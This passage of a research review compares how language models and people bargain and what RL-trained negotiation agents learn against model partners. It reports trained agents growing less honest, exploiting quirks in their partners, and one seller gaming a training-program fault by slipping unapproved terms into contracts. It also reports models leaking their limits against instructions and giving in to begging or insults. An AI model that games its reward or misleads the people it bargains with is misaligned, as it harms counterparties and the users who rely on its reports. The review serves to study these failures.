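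Chang also used partners that followed tit-for-tat, answering concessions with concessions. The simpler version copied the proportional change in the agent's offers separately for each item. The agent tended to adjust its demand for the first item, which it valued least, and the partner, which valued that item most, responded by conceding on it. The agent learned to push for all of the other two items, a division that gives it 5 points and the partner 3, whereas the Nash bargaining solution would give them 4 each. The agent exploited a quirk in how the program calculated its concessions. People often return favours, but few would do so by giving up the thing they want most in exchange for something the other side hardly cares about.

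A more sophisticated tit-for-tat partner measured how much it gained from each of the agent's concessions, estimated from earlier offers what the agent wanted, and replied with a concession of similar value chosen to suit the agent. Against this partner, the same kind of agent learned to settle close to the Nash solution within four moves. This suggests a partner with fewer faults can teach an agent to bargain more fairly, although the deal here also lost value over time, which gave the agent another reason to settle quickly.

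## How do language models bargain differently from people?

Developers don't write a language model's bargaining habits as explicit rules, so they can find its faults as a stand-in for people only by comparing the two. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave people and models the same negotiation task or the same customer role. The models generally agree more readily than people, give away more and guard their limits less carefully, which makes them easier to exploit. They are harder to exploit in a few respects, and in some games they behave much as people do.

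In most of these studies, people bargained only with people and models only with models. A low price may therefore come from a tough buyer, a soft seller or both.

### One house, two kinds of negotiator

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had haggled over the same house in an earlier experiment. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, leaving a $10,000 surplus to divide. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The seller's share in the table is calculated from the median price.

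| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 5.3 |

With the last two models, the seller gained nothing or lost money in at least half of the deals. The buyers' offers clustered around $225,000, which was the seller's secret limit. Some buyers may have learned this limit from the sellers, because three of the four models often revealed their limit early when selling, against their instructions. A buyer could also have arrived at $225,000 by chance, because it is a round number somewhat below the asking price.

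Shah and colleagues also measured how each party timed its concessions. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers and calculated

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

where *T* is the number of turns and *a* sets how steep the curve is. A party that makes its concessions in one short burst scores near 1, and a party that concedes steadily scores near 0. Model sellers scored between 0.56 and 0.74, and human sellers scored 0.72, so the models conceded at much the same rhythm as people but gave away more. Among buyers, people scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008. Shah and colleagues read the low score as a sign of over-compliance, which is doubtful, since these buyers typically paid the lowest price that a seller could accept without a loss. The index measures when a party moves, not how far.

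### Readier to agree

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded colored chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colors. On each turn one player proposed a swap, and the other two accepted or refused it. Each person played two games and was paid their gains from one of them in real money.

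People tended to propose swapping similar numbers of chips. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals would have lost them money. Other models accepted most of these offers, while people refused each other's offers more often. In the game with three colors, groups of GPT-4o players still achieved 62% of the largest possible gain, compared with 59% for people. When everyone makes generous offers, the group's total gain suffers little because what one player gives up goes to another. But Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding opponents could exploit the models' tendency to concede.

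Language models also reached agreement more readily than people in supply-chain bargaining. *Talking terms*, by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, compared models with results from an earlier human experiment in which suppliers and retailers negotiated contracts. The models' greater readiness to agree raised the two firms' combined profit but could also divide it less equally. Newer models also usually reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models, and 98.9% ended in agreement. The study had no human group, so this figure doesn't measure the gap between models and people.

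Some models are less accommodating. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86.4% of its negotiations as a buyer and 94.9% as a seller when a deal could benefit both sides. Some older models closed far fewer deals. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in only 28% of games, and GPT-3.5 in 46%. Their test allowed at most ten rounds and counted a deal only if both sides' private notes matched, so many of these failures may reflect confusion rather than firmness.

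A model that walks away fairly often can still concede a lot when it bargains. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining surplus in each round, a rate at which it would have given up 96% after three rounds. It kept only 24.3% of the surplus in the deals it closed.

### Splitting the difference

An anchor is an opening number that pulls later ones towards it. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, looked for anchoring with NegotiationArena, a collection of bargaining games for language models. When GPT-4 played both buyer and seller in 100 games, the seller's first price and the final price had a correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that they always ranked in the same order. Anchoring also affects people, and the study did not include people playing the same games, so it doesn't show that models are more susceptible. The correlation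 may also overstate the effect, because the seller's cost varied from game to game. A seller with a higher cost has reason to ask for more and hold out for more, even if the opening price doesn't influence the buyer.

The GPT-4 players also tended to split the difference, answering with a price about halfway between the last two offers. If the seller opens at *p*₁, the buyer answers *p*₂ and both then follow this rule exactly, the price approaches

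(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂) / 3

Suppose a rice seller asks $1.70 and the buyer offers $1.10. The next offers are $1.40, $1.25 and about $1.33, and they converge on $1.30. If the seller had asked $2.00, the price would have approached $1.40, so raising the opening price by 30 cents raises the final price by 10 cents.

A buyer who keeps offering $1.10 does better still. The seller comes down to $1.40, then $1.25, then about $1.18, halving the gap each time until it reaches $1.10. The best response to a partner that always splits the difference is therefore to repeat the same offer, if the offer is within the partner's limit and there is enough time. People often split the difference too, but many would presumably stop once they noticed the other side wasn't moving.

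*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes an exchange in which a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $350 and a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller refused, asking for $375. The buyer then lowered its offer, and the seller still made a deal. The paper suggests that this move would have stalled the negotiation with a human seller, which is plausible but untested.

As a buyer, GPT-4 sometimes compromised needlessly by bidding above the asking price, which few human shoppers would ever do. Bianchi and colleagues gave some GPT-4 buyers a willingness to pay about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers answered the asking price with a higher bid in 41% of games, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. Telling them to be self-interested made no significant difference.

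### Limits that leak

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested how well language models keep to their limits when they buy and sell on people's behalf. The researchers set some budgets below the seller's cost so that the right answer was to refuse the deal. Some buyers spent more than their budget anyway, and some sellers sold at a loss. Buyers with large budgets often overpaid, typically after answering a seller's early question about how much they could spend. A human shopper might also answer that question, but most people have heard it before and know why salespeople ask it.

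A model may also treat its limit as its goal. In about 20% of its selling games in NegotiationArena, GPT-3.5 treated its production cost of 40 as the price it should sell for, and so had no reason to hold out for a profit. Kirshner and colleagues used this dependence on instructions to the model's advantage. When they told supplier agents that their costs were higher than they really were, the suppliers got better terms, though the retailers and the supply chain as a whole did worse.

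An agent in training may therefore be able to learn its partner's limit just by asking. Liu and colleagues' check on the seller's replies prevents sales below cost, but such a check doesn't stop a seller from mentioning its cost or giving up its entire profit.

### Begging and insults

The best-known evidence that models give in to emotional appeals comes from NegotiationArena. Bianchi and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, then paired it with an ordinary copy. Over 80 games per pairing, the desperate copy could raise its payoff by 20%. They told another copy to be cunning and to humiliate its opponent. In a game about dividing $100, this copy got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults, because more of its games ended with no deal. Bianchi and colleagues note that anger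 between people can likewise be profitable but is risky.

Newer models probably still have this weakness. Liu and colleagues tested the much more recent GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, as a buyer against a seller that pleaded desperately for a better price. Its average reward was close to zero. It may have paid nearly its full budget out of apparent sympathy, but walking away also earns zero, so the score alone doesn't prove that the begging worked. The buyer they had trained by reinforcement learning kept a positive share of the surplus. Against an insulting seller, it kept half (0.501), more than three times as much as the most capable untrained models. A developer who wants a less gullible partner could therefore train it to bargain, but a partner that ignores every plea may be no more humanlike than one that always gives in.

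There is also evidence that some models resist emotional pressure. In *EQ-Negotiator* (2025), large models playing debt collectors coped better than small ones with debtors who cheated, threatened or played the victim. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a model facing a desperate opponent wrote in its private reasoning, "Their emotional appeal seems like a negotiation tactic." In another passage, the opponent's emotional state is taken as a sign that the offer is a true bottom line. The same plea can thus fail or succeed depending on the model and the personality in its instructions.

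The effect also depends on which side expresses the emotion. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned six emotions to buyers and sellers played by five models. The buyer's emotion most influenced whether they reached a deal, while the seller's mainly affected how the bargaining went, including the pattern of concessions. None of these studies had people face the same pleas and insults in the same negotiation, so they can't show whether the models gave in more than people would have.

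### Customers who rarely complain

More direct comparisons exist outside bargaining. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people and simulated users brought the same 165 requests about flights and shop orders to the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The table compares the people's messages with those GPT-4o wrote as the customer.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
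| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something went wrong, people blamed the agent more often, while simulated customers tended to politely try another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The categories for these reactions rely on word lists and patterns, so they show only the general tone of a conversation, not what a customer did after a particular mistake.

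The likeness score for each measure is twice the smaller of the two figures, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 on this scale. An overall index combines these scores with how closely the agent's success rates and the users' ratings match between simulators and people. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small trial, instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more human, but the agent's success rates matched those with people less closely.

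People also vary more than a single simulator. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited customers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error across levels of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The agent's success rate also changed with the model that played the customer, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

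The evidence on whether language models negotiate with less variety than people is mixed. In the house sale, people used a wider range of tactics than the models. Half of GPT-4.1-nano's negotiations relied mainly on setting an anchor and conceding gradually, compared with 18% of the human ones, while people more often listened and asked questions (30%, against less than 5% for any of the models). But the models' prices varied at least as much as people's, because most people settled close to the midpoint. Qian and colleagues describe an experimental marketplace, run by Imas and others, in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people bargained directly with each other. A developer can therefore get variety from language models, but probably not by training against one model with one set of instructions.

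Researchers have studied memory of past treatment the least. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of simulated people played ten rounds of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The average offer fell by about a third, from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals rose to 19.0% in the seventh round, then fell to about 2% by the end, even though offers had worsened. The paper describes these results as consistent with published experiments on people, but it had no human group of its own. An agent that trained with these players could learn that resistance to bad treatment is temporary.

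### Where models are harder to exploit

Some tactics that work on people depend on the other side noticing that it is in a weak position. Shah and colleagues repeated the house sale with six combinations of time pressure and outside alternatives. When GPT-4o-mini also had details of the house and its neighborhood, its median price was $225,000 in all six, so a seller with a strong alternative got no more than one with a weak one. GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near the buyer's limit of $235,000 in every case. Hurrying such a partner, or mentioning a better offer elsewhere, may therefore make no difference. But the models played both sides, so the stronger party may have failed to use its advantage.

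A few models also bargain harder than the people in the house sale, who split the surplus evenly. In the bilateral-trade experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 72.6% of the surplus as a seller and still closed 91.7% of its negotiations. Its opponents were other models, which may explain some of its success. Models may also bluff more often than people. In the house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people, but with only 100 negotiations per model, the difference could be chance.

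Simulated customers can likewise be more difficult than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. The first gap is partly a selection effect, because an agent that fails a task five times may still succeed on the sixth attempt. Across all levels, the agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with Americans, so the errors largely canceled out.

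### Where models resemble people

Kirshner and colleagues concluded that their models generally negotiated like people and relied on simple rules of thumb. The same negotiating styles also seem to work for both. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an MIT competition in which people submitted instructions for agents that then negotiated with each other. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and agents with more dominant instructions claimed more value in the deals they made. Both findings agree with older research on human negotiators. However, the entrants chose their own instructions, so the warm agents may have differed from the others in other ways too.

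The most familiar evidence that language models bargain like people comes from the ultimatum game. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which language models also refused low offers, to a degree that depended on the model and its instructions.

Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to refuse low offers only in an unfamiliar version of the ultimatum game. In the standard version it accepted practically every offer above zero, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name, so it had probably learned the textbook answer. When they added a turn that didn't change the logic of the final decision, GPT-4 became less likely to accept offers as they became less fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* summarizes studies in which models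 also stopped refusing low offers when explicitly instructed to act as purely rational maximizers. A developer who gives a simulated seller such instructions to make it a tougher opponent may therefore remove one of the reactions that would have taught the negotiation agent not to demand too much.

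## What do agents learn against language-model partners?

Agents that train with language-model partners learn to open with more extreme offers and to hold out longer. They also become less honest, although there is little evidence that lying helps them much. Some of what they learn also works on a language model they didn't train with, but some of it depends on faults in their training partners that few people would share.

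### A price and a message in every round

In the bargaining game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used for training, the buyer and the seller each send a price and a short message in every round before seeing the other's. They have a deal as soon as the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and the buyer pays the midpoint. For example, a bid of $1.60 and an ask of $1.40 make a deal at $1.50. If the bid doesn't reach the ask within four rounds, both earn nothing.

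Under this rule, a seller can gain a lot by guessing the buyer's next bid. Every ten cents it adds to its ask raises the price by five cents, until the ask passes the bid and the round fails, so the best ask equals the bid. An agent that meets the same partner thousands of times can learn roughly what that partner will bid and profit from this without persuading the partner of anything.

The agents were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One copy was trained as either the buyer or the seller, while an unchanged copy played the other side. The trained copy was given both reservation prices, but its partner was given only its own and the range of possible values for the other.

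For each bargaining situation, the learner made 16 attempts. Training ranked them from worst to best by the share of the surplus they won, and gave each attempt the weight

(rank − 8.5) / (standard deviation of the ranks)

Without ties, the standard deviation is 4.61, so the best attempt has a weight of 1.63 and the worst has −1.63. An attempt that wins by one cent counts as much as one that wins by fifty. Ranking keeps outliers from dominating the training, but it gives full credit to tactics with a very small advantage.

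Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4 in the transcript of each test negotiation where at least one side didn't know the other's limit.

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything the other side claims |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but with distrust |
| 2 | Doesn't mislead, but keeps damaging information to itself | Weighs claims critically |
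| 3 | Is fairly open about its limit while pursuing its own interest | Tends to trust claims and doesn't push back |
| 4 | Helps the other side even against its own interest | Trusts the other side even against its own interest |

In one test of untrained models, a bread seller that could accept $1.32 insisted that it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price. It scored 0 for honesty. A banana seller that truthfully named its limit of $1.20 and still sold for $1.55 scored 3. Most untrained models scored closer to the bread seller. The five that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit.

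### Better prices, less honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO. GRPO stops adjusting a word's probability once it has changed by about 20% in an update, whereas CISPO keeps adjusting every word. The table compares each trained agent with its untrained version in the setting it trained for. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus, so a change of 0.45 is worth 45 cents when the surplus is a dollar.

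| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in its average gain | Change in its honesty | Change in its partner's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 | +0.46 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 | +0.02 |

All four agents got much better prices and became less honest. The CISPO seller charged more than the GRPO seller but gained less overall, because it demanded too much and lost more deals. Its agreement rate with its training partner fell by 28 percentage points, while the GRPO seller's fell by 13.

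If the agents had earned their money by lying, their partners should have looked more trusting, but only the GRPO seller's partner did. The changes in credulity for the other three partners are too small to distinguish from chance. One of those three faced the CISPO seller, which was the least honest of the four agents and raised its price the most. The ratings are inconclusive, because they come from a single model's reading of the transcripts, and a partner that is selling may sound skeptical while it lowers its price.

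Another experiment suggests that dishonesty and profit are only loosely connected. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the CISPO buyer on its raw gains instead of its ranks, its honesty fell half as much (0.18 instead of 0.36), but it still lowered the price by almost as much (0.40 of the surplus instead of 0.46). The GRPO buyer, however, became almost as dishonest without ranking as with it.

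An agent's honesty rating can fall slightly even if the agent hasn't learned to lie. In some tests against a trained buyer, the unchanged seller's rating also fell by about 0.1. Tougher bargaining may lead the same model to make more misleading statements, or it may make the judge more severe. The trained agents' ratings fell several times as much, so these effects alone are unlikely to explain those drops.

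The results also depended on whether the agents knew each other's limits. In further tests, neither side did, as is usual between strangers. The trained sellers still got higher prices in the deals they closed, by almost half of the surplus, but their average gains were 0.10 (GRPO) and 0.28 (CISPO) lower than before training. Since a higher price always helps the seller in a completed deal, the loss must come from failed negotiations. The sellers had learned to ask for nearly everything the buyer could pay, and they kept making high demands when they no longer knew the buyer's limit. The trained buyers' average gains were still 0.14 and 0.10 higher than before training.

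### A buyer that bids above its limit

On a price scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's, the CISPO seller closed its deals at an average of 1.025. The buyer's average gain fell from 0.631 of the surplus before the seller's training to −0.029 after it, so the buyer would have been better off refusing to bargain.

The buyer contributed to this. In this game, the price is the midpoint between the bid and an ask that is no higher, so the price never exceeds the bid. Whenever the buyer paid more than its limit, it must have bid above that limit. A lie about the seller's costs couldn't justify such a bid, because the buyer's instructions said that it could always buy the same item elsewhere at its limit. The seller had found a quirk in its partner, which stopped keeping to its limit when the asking price was high enough, and nothing in the game prevented the deal.

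In a separate experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, one model learned both roles by playing against itself. In one example, the item was a 5 kg bag of salt, for which the buyer could pay up to $6.17 and the seller could accept as little as $4.52. Before training, the buyer immediately bid its limit, the seller asked $5.50, and they settled at $5.84. After training, the buyer bid $5.50 and the seller asked $7.00. They settled in the next round at $6.50, 33 cents above the buyer's limit.

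Training barely changed the messages. The trained seller wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties", much as the untrained one had. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the offers caused the harm while the language stayed bland. This suggests that the seller was exploiting a quirk in its partner more than a false belief, but the messages are one example from self-play, and those of agents trained in a single role may not have been as bland.

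The ratings for this example raise a doubt about the honesty scale. GPT-5.2, the judge, gave the trained salt seller a 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit, although the seller's opening message contains no such claim. The seller may have lied in the second round, or the judge may have counted the $7.00 ask as a false statement. If the judge often does this, some of the measured dishonesty is hard bargaining.

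When the model played against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour in most settings rather than toward a fair compromise. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 0.14 of the surplus.

### How a buyer learned to open low

Liu and colleagues designed their training to prevent both sides from breaking their limits, by penalizing bids above the buyer's budget and blocking sales below the seller's cost. For a deal at price *P*, the reward is

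*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. When the budget is larger than the cost, *R* is the buyer's share of the surplus. When the budget is smaller, any deal the seller can accept gives the buyer a negative reward, and leaving gives it 0.

The buyer learned to keep to its budget and to leave negotiations where no good deal was possible. The share of negotiations in which it bid above its budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%, and its average reward when no good deal was possible rose from −0.44 towards zero. Both behaviours are useful with any seller, since neither depends on the seller being gullible.

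Learning to get a low price took longer, and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. In the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, which improved its deals. Between updates 12 and 20 it opened so low that sellers kept refusing, negotiations ran longer, and the agreement rate reached its lowest point. A few excellent deals offset the many failures, so the average reward stayed flat. From update 20 to 30 the buyer opened slightly higher and reached more agreements. It then opened lower again, but the agreement rate stayed at about 90%.

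Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. They argue that by then the buyer could talk a seller into accepting a price that would earlier have ended the negotiation. The training curves are consistent with this, but they would look similar if the buyer had instead learned the sequence of offers that this particular seller tends to accept, including how much to concede and when to stop. Liu and colleagues don't report a test that keeps the buyer's prices but replaces its messages with neutral ones, which would separate the two explanations.

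The cologne dialogue, in which the buyer falsely claimed that it could go no higher than $30, doesn't settle the question either. The seller bluffed too. Its cost was $23.24, but it answered the buyer's first offer by saying that it couldn't go below $30. It then refused $25 and asked for $35, before accepting $30. In its private notes, the seller wrote that the buyer had "capped their offer at $30", so it seems to have taken the claim seriously. But $30 was also the minimum the seller had named at the start, so the offer might have succeeded without the lie.

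The buyer kept 79% of the surplus in this deal. Before training, the same model had opened at $50, said its maximum budget was $56, and paid $56. The most obvious improvement was that it stopped revealing its limit, which is not dishonest.

### Ambitious openings and soft sellers

Other training programs produce more ambitious opening offers too. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model to act for a user in six simulated negotiations, including DealOrNoDeal, scheduling a meeting, and haggling over items listed for sale on Craigslist. Training raised the share of the buyer's opening offers that were below its target price from 3% to 78%. Reinforcement learning alone could not improve the model's Craigslist haggling because the untrained model so rarely opened low. The researchers first had to train it to imitate examples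 of successful bargaining.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found a similar change in sellers. They trained four models of different sizes to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as the price of a car, its interior and a service plan. Scores run from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a walk-away scores −0.3. Before training, the largest model named specific terms in its first message in 26.0% of negotiations. After training at the higher of two standard learning rates, it did so in 99.7%. If the buyers had accepted those first proposals unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.757, and the deals it reached were worth only 0.135 less.

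Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether opening with specific terms made the sellers earn more. Among the sellers trained at this rate, the one that improved most opened that way in only 20.7% of negotiations. Testing for a causal effect would require sellers that all start with the same proposal.

Opening ambitiously is ordinary hard bargaining, but an agent can learn to take it too far when its partner concedes very easily, as some simulated sellers do. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer kept 84% of the surplus in its deals with an ordinary seller. In one of Hua and colleagues' price games, a buyer scores 1 by paying the lowest price the seller can accept. The much larger GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 without special training, so its simulated sellers gave away almost all of the surplus. In Shah and colleagues' comparison, the people who negotiated over the house typically split the surplus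 evenly.

A seller that can't sell below cost but regularly settles just above it still teaches the buyer that insisting on a very low price carries little risk. For the buyer to learn a more realistic lesson, the seller would need a reason to refuse a poor deal, such as other customers or a tendency to reject insulting offers.

### A seller the buyer had never met

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested their agents only in simulation, and they tested the agents trained in a single role against unchanged copies of the model those agents had trained with. The results therefore can't show whether the tactics work on other models or on people. Liu and colleagues tested their buyer with GPT-5.4 as the seller, a stronger model from a different company. The buyer still earned more than any other model they tested, and they conclude that it had learned general strategies instead of exploiting patterns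 in its training partner.

| Buyer | Reward with training seller | Reward with GPT-5.4 seller | Agreement rate with training seller | Agreement rate with GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 0.77 | 0.41 | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Same model before training | 0.01 | −0.27 | 73.4% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 91.2% | 90.6% |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half with the new seller. GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by more than half, so the new seller was tougher, and the trained buyer's drop doesn't mean that half of its skill was useless. The agreement rates are more informative. The two strong untrained models closed about as many deals as before, while the trained buyer's agreement rate fell by 17 percentage points. We would expect this from an agent that had learned how hard it could push one seller and then met a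 less patient one. However, the untrained version of the same model also lost 13 points with the new seller, so some of the weakness probably comes from the model itself.

Training raised the buyer's reward by 0.75 with the seller it trained with and by 0.68 with GPT-5.4, a new simulated seller, so the transfer ratio, calculated as it was for people, is 0.90. Much of the 0.68 gain comes from avoiding penalties, so the ratio supports Liu and colleagues' claim less strongly than it seems to. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the untrained buyer bid above its budget in 32.4% of negotiations and lost a full point each time. If those negotiations counted as zero for both buyers, the ratio would be about 0.55. By this rough estimate, almost all of what the buyer learned about staying within its budget carried over to GPT-5.4, as did about half of what it learned about getting a better price.

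Even this estimate is uncertain, because the published figures for the GPT-5.4 seller are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward and as its share of the surplus in completed deals. The two can't be equal, because a quarter of the negotiations failed. If the share is correct, the reward should be about 0.31, and the ratio without penalties falls to about 0.4.

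Liu and colleagues also gave the original seller three difficult personalities, and the trained buyer's persistence sometimes saved deals. With an insulting seller, it reached agreement in 73% of negotiations, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4. With a seller that refused almost every offer, it reached agreement in 40%, compared with 7%. With a begging seller, the trained buyer reached agreement less often than GPT-5.4, in 77% of negotiations compared with 89%. Begging hardly affected GPT-5.4's reward, which was 0.38 instead of the usual 0.40. The seller that refused almost every offer brought GPT-5.4's reward close to zero, not the begging seller as stated earlier.

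### A gain with only one family of models

Testing with only one new partner can make a tactic look more general than it is. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them with two new buyers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained at ten times the basic learning rate, improved its average score across the two buyers by 0.050. Its score rose by 0.112 with GPT-5.6-Terra but changed by −0.012 with Claude Sonnet 5, which is indistinguishable from no change.

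This seller had learned to refuse to make concessions. Its average result in completed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.582, while its agreement rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated the same kind of refusal in all twelve of its turns. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that this tactic worked on the OpenAI models it had trained with but not on the Anthropic one. They tested only one model from each company, so the difference may not hold for the companies' other models.

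The seller also learned to exploit a fault in the training program. During training, a seller could add new terms to the message in which it accepted an offer, and the program wrote them into the contract without asking the buyer. The small seller added terms to 56% of its acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers. These additions had no effect in the tests, where the program ignored them, and a person who read the contract would presumably object to them. A developer who checks only the simulated partner's replies would miss this kind of exploit, because the partner never gets to reply to the added terms.

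The seller's messages had also deteriorated. The buyer could see stray fragments of computer code in 91.6% of the seller's turns, and the seller sometimes left template placeholders unfilled, offering a company "specializing in [mention your specialty]". The training penalized messages that the program could not parse, but the reward did not measure whether messages would look strange to a reader.

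Better-performing sellers also had habits that a person might find baffling. The largest seller, trained at three times the basic rate, had the highest score and closed every negotiation. Yet in the car-selling tests, it wrote 78.1% of its opening messages as if it were the buyer. The simulated buyers evidently ignored the confusion and kept bargaining, so it didn't hurt the seller's results.

The sellers also learned to find better contracts, in which each side got more of what it cared about. When the two largest models trained at this rate, their buyers lost only about half of what the sellers gained, and the rest of the gain came from these contracts. At the basic rate, the buyers' losses were about 90% of the sellers' gains. People should welcome a better trade more readily than a higher price, since it can leave both sides better off, and finding one doesn't depend on the buyer being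 credulous.

### From one game to another

An agent may also learn tactics that suit only one type of negotiation. Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each of six games, then tested every copy on all six. Training on Craigslist haggling, one of the two price games, raised the score in the other from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on that other game raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50.

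The copy trained on the second price game did worse in a simulated job interview, where an employer and a worker settle five terms including salary and holidays. Its score fell from 0.48 to 0.37, possibly because insisting works well when there is only a price to discuss, but a job contract requires each side to give way on some terms in return for others. Training on scheduling meetings lowered the job-interview score even more, to 0.31, and lowered the Craigslist score to 0.17.

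The reward can also encourage an agent to take risks. In DealOrNoDeal and two other games, Hua and colleagues did not use the raw score. They first calculated a benchmark *m* for each situation. In DealOrNoDeal, this is usually the highest score a player could get from an efficient division that leaves neither player preferring the other's share. If *z* is the agent's score as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

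*r* = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)]

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The result is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at the benchmark. Hua and colleagues chose it so that training would distinguish most sharply between deals slightly better and slightly worse than the benchmark.

The curve can also encourage risky demands when the benchmark is high. Suppose the benchmark is 8 points out of 10, and the agent can either accept 8 points or demand all 10 and risk a walk-away. With raw scores, the demand is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. On the curve, 8 points earn a reward of 0.68, so the threshold falls to 68%. An agent trained this way has a reason to risk losing nearly a third of its deals for the last two points, even if its simulated partner behaves exactly like a person.

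## What happened when trained negotiators met people?

Agents trained in simulation usually got more out of each deal with people than untrained agents did, but they closed fewer deals. The lost deals often cancelled the gain, and the people they bargained with tended to do worse. The direct evidence comes from five studies published between 2017 and 2023, all of which used systems much weaker than today's language models. For example, when Lewis and colleagues' imitation model talked to a copy of itself, 76% of its messages were exact copies from its training data.

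As of October 2026, no published study seems to have had people bargain with a modern language model that learned to negotiate in simulation. Liu and colleagues, and Tabacof and Joglekar, tested their trained agents against other language models. People have bargained with recent models in other studies, but those models relied on written instructions, sometimes with supporting software. In *PieArena* (2026), students sold to a language-model buyer in a classroom exercise, and 92.1% of the 89 sessions ended in a deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with instructed agents by March 2024. Neither study can show whether tactics learned against a simulated partner work on people.

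### More points per deal, fewer deals
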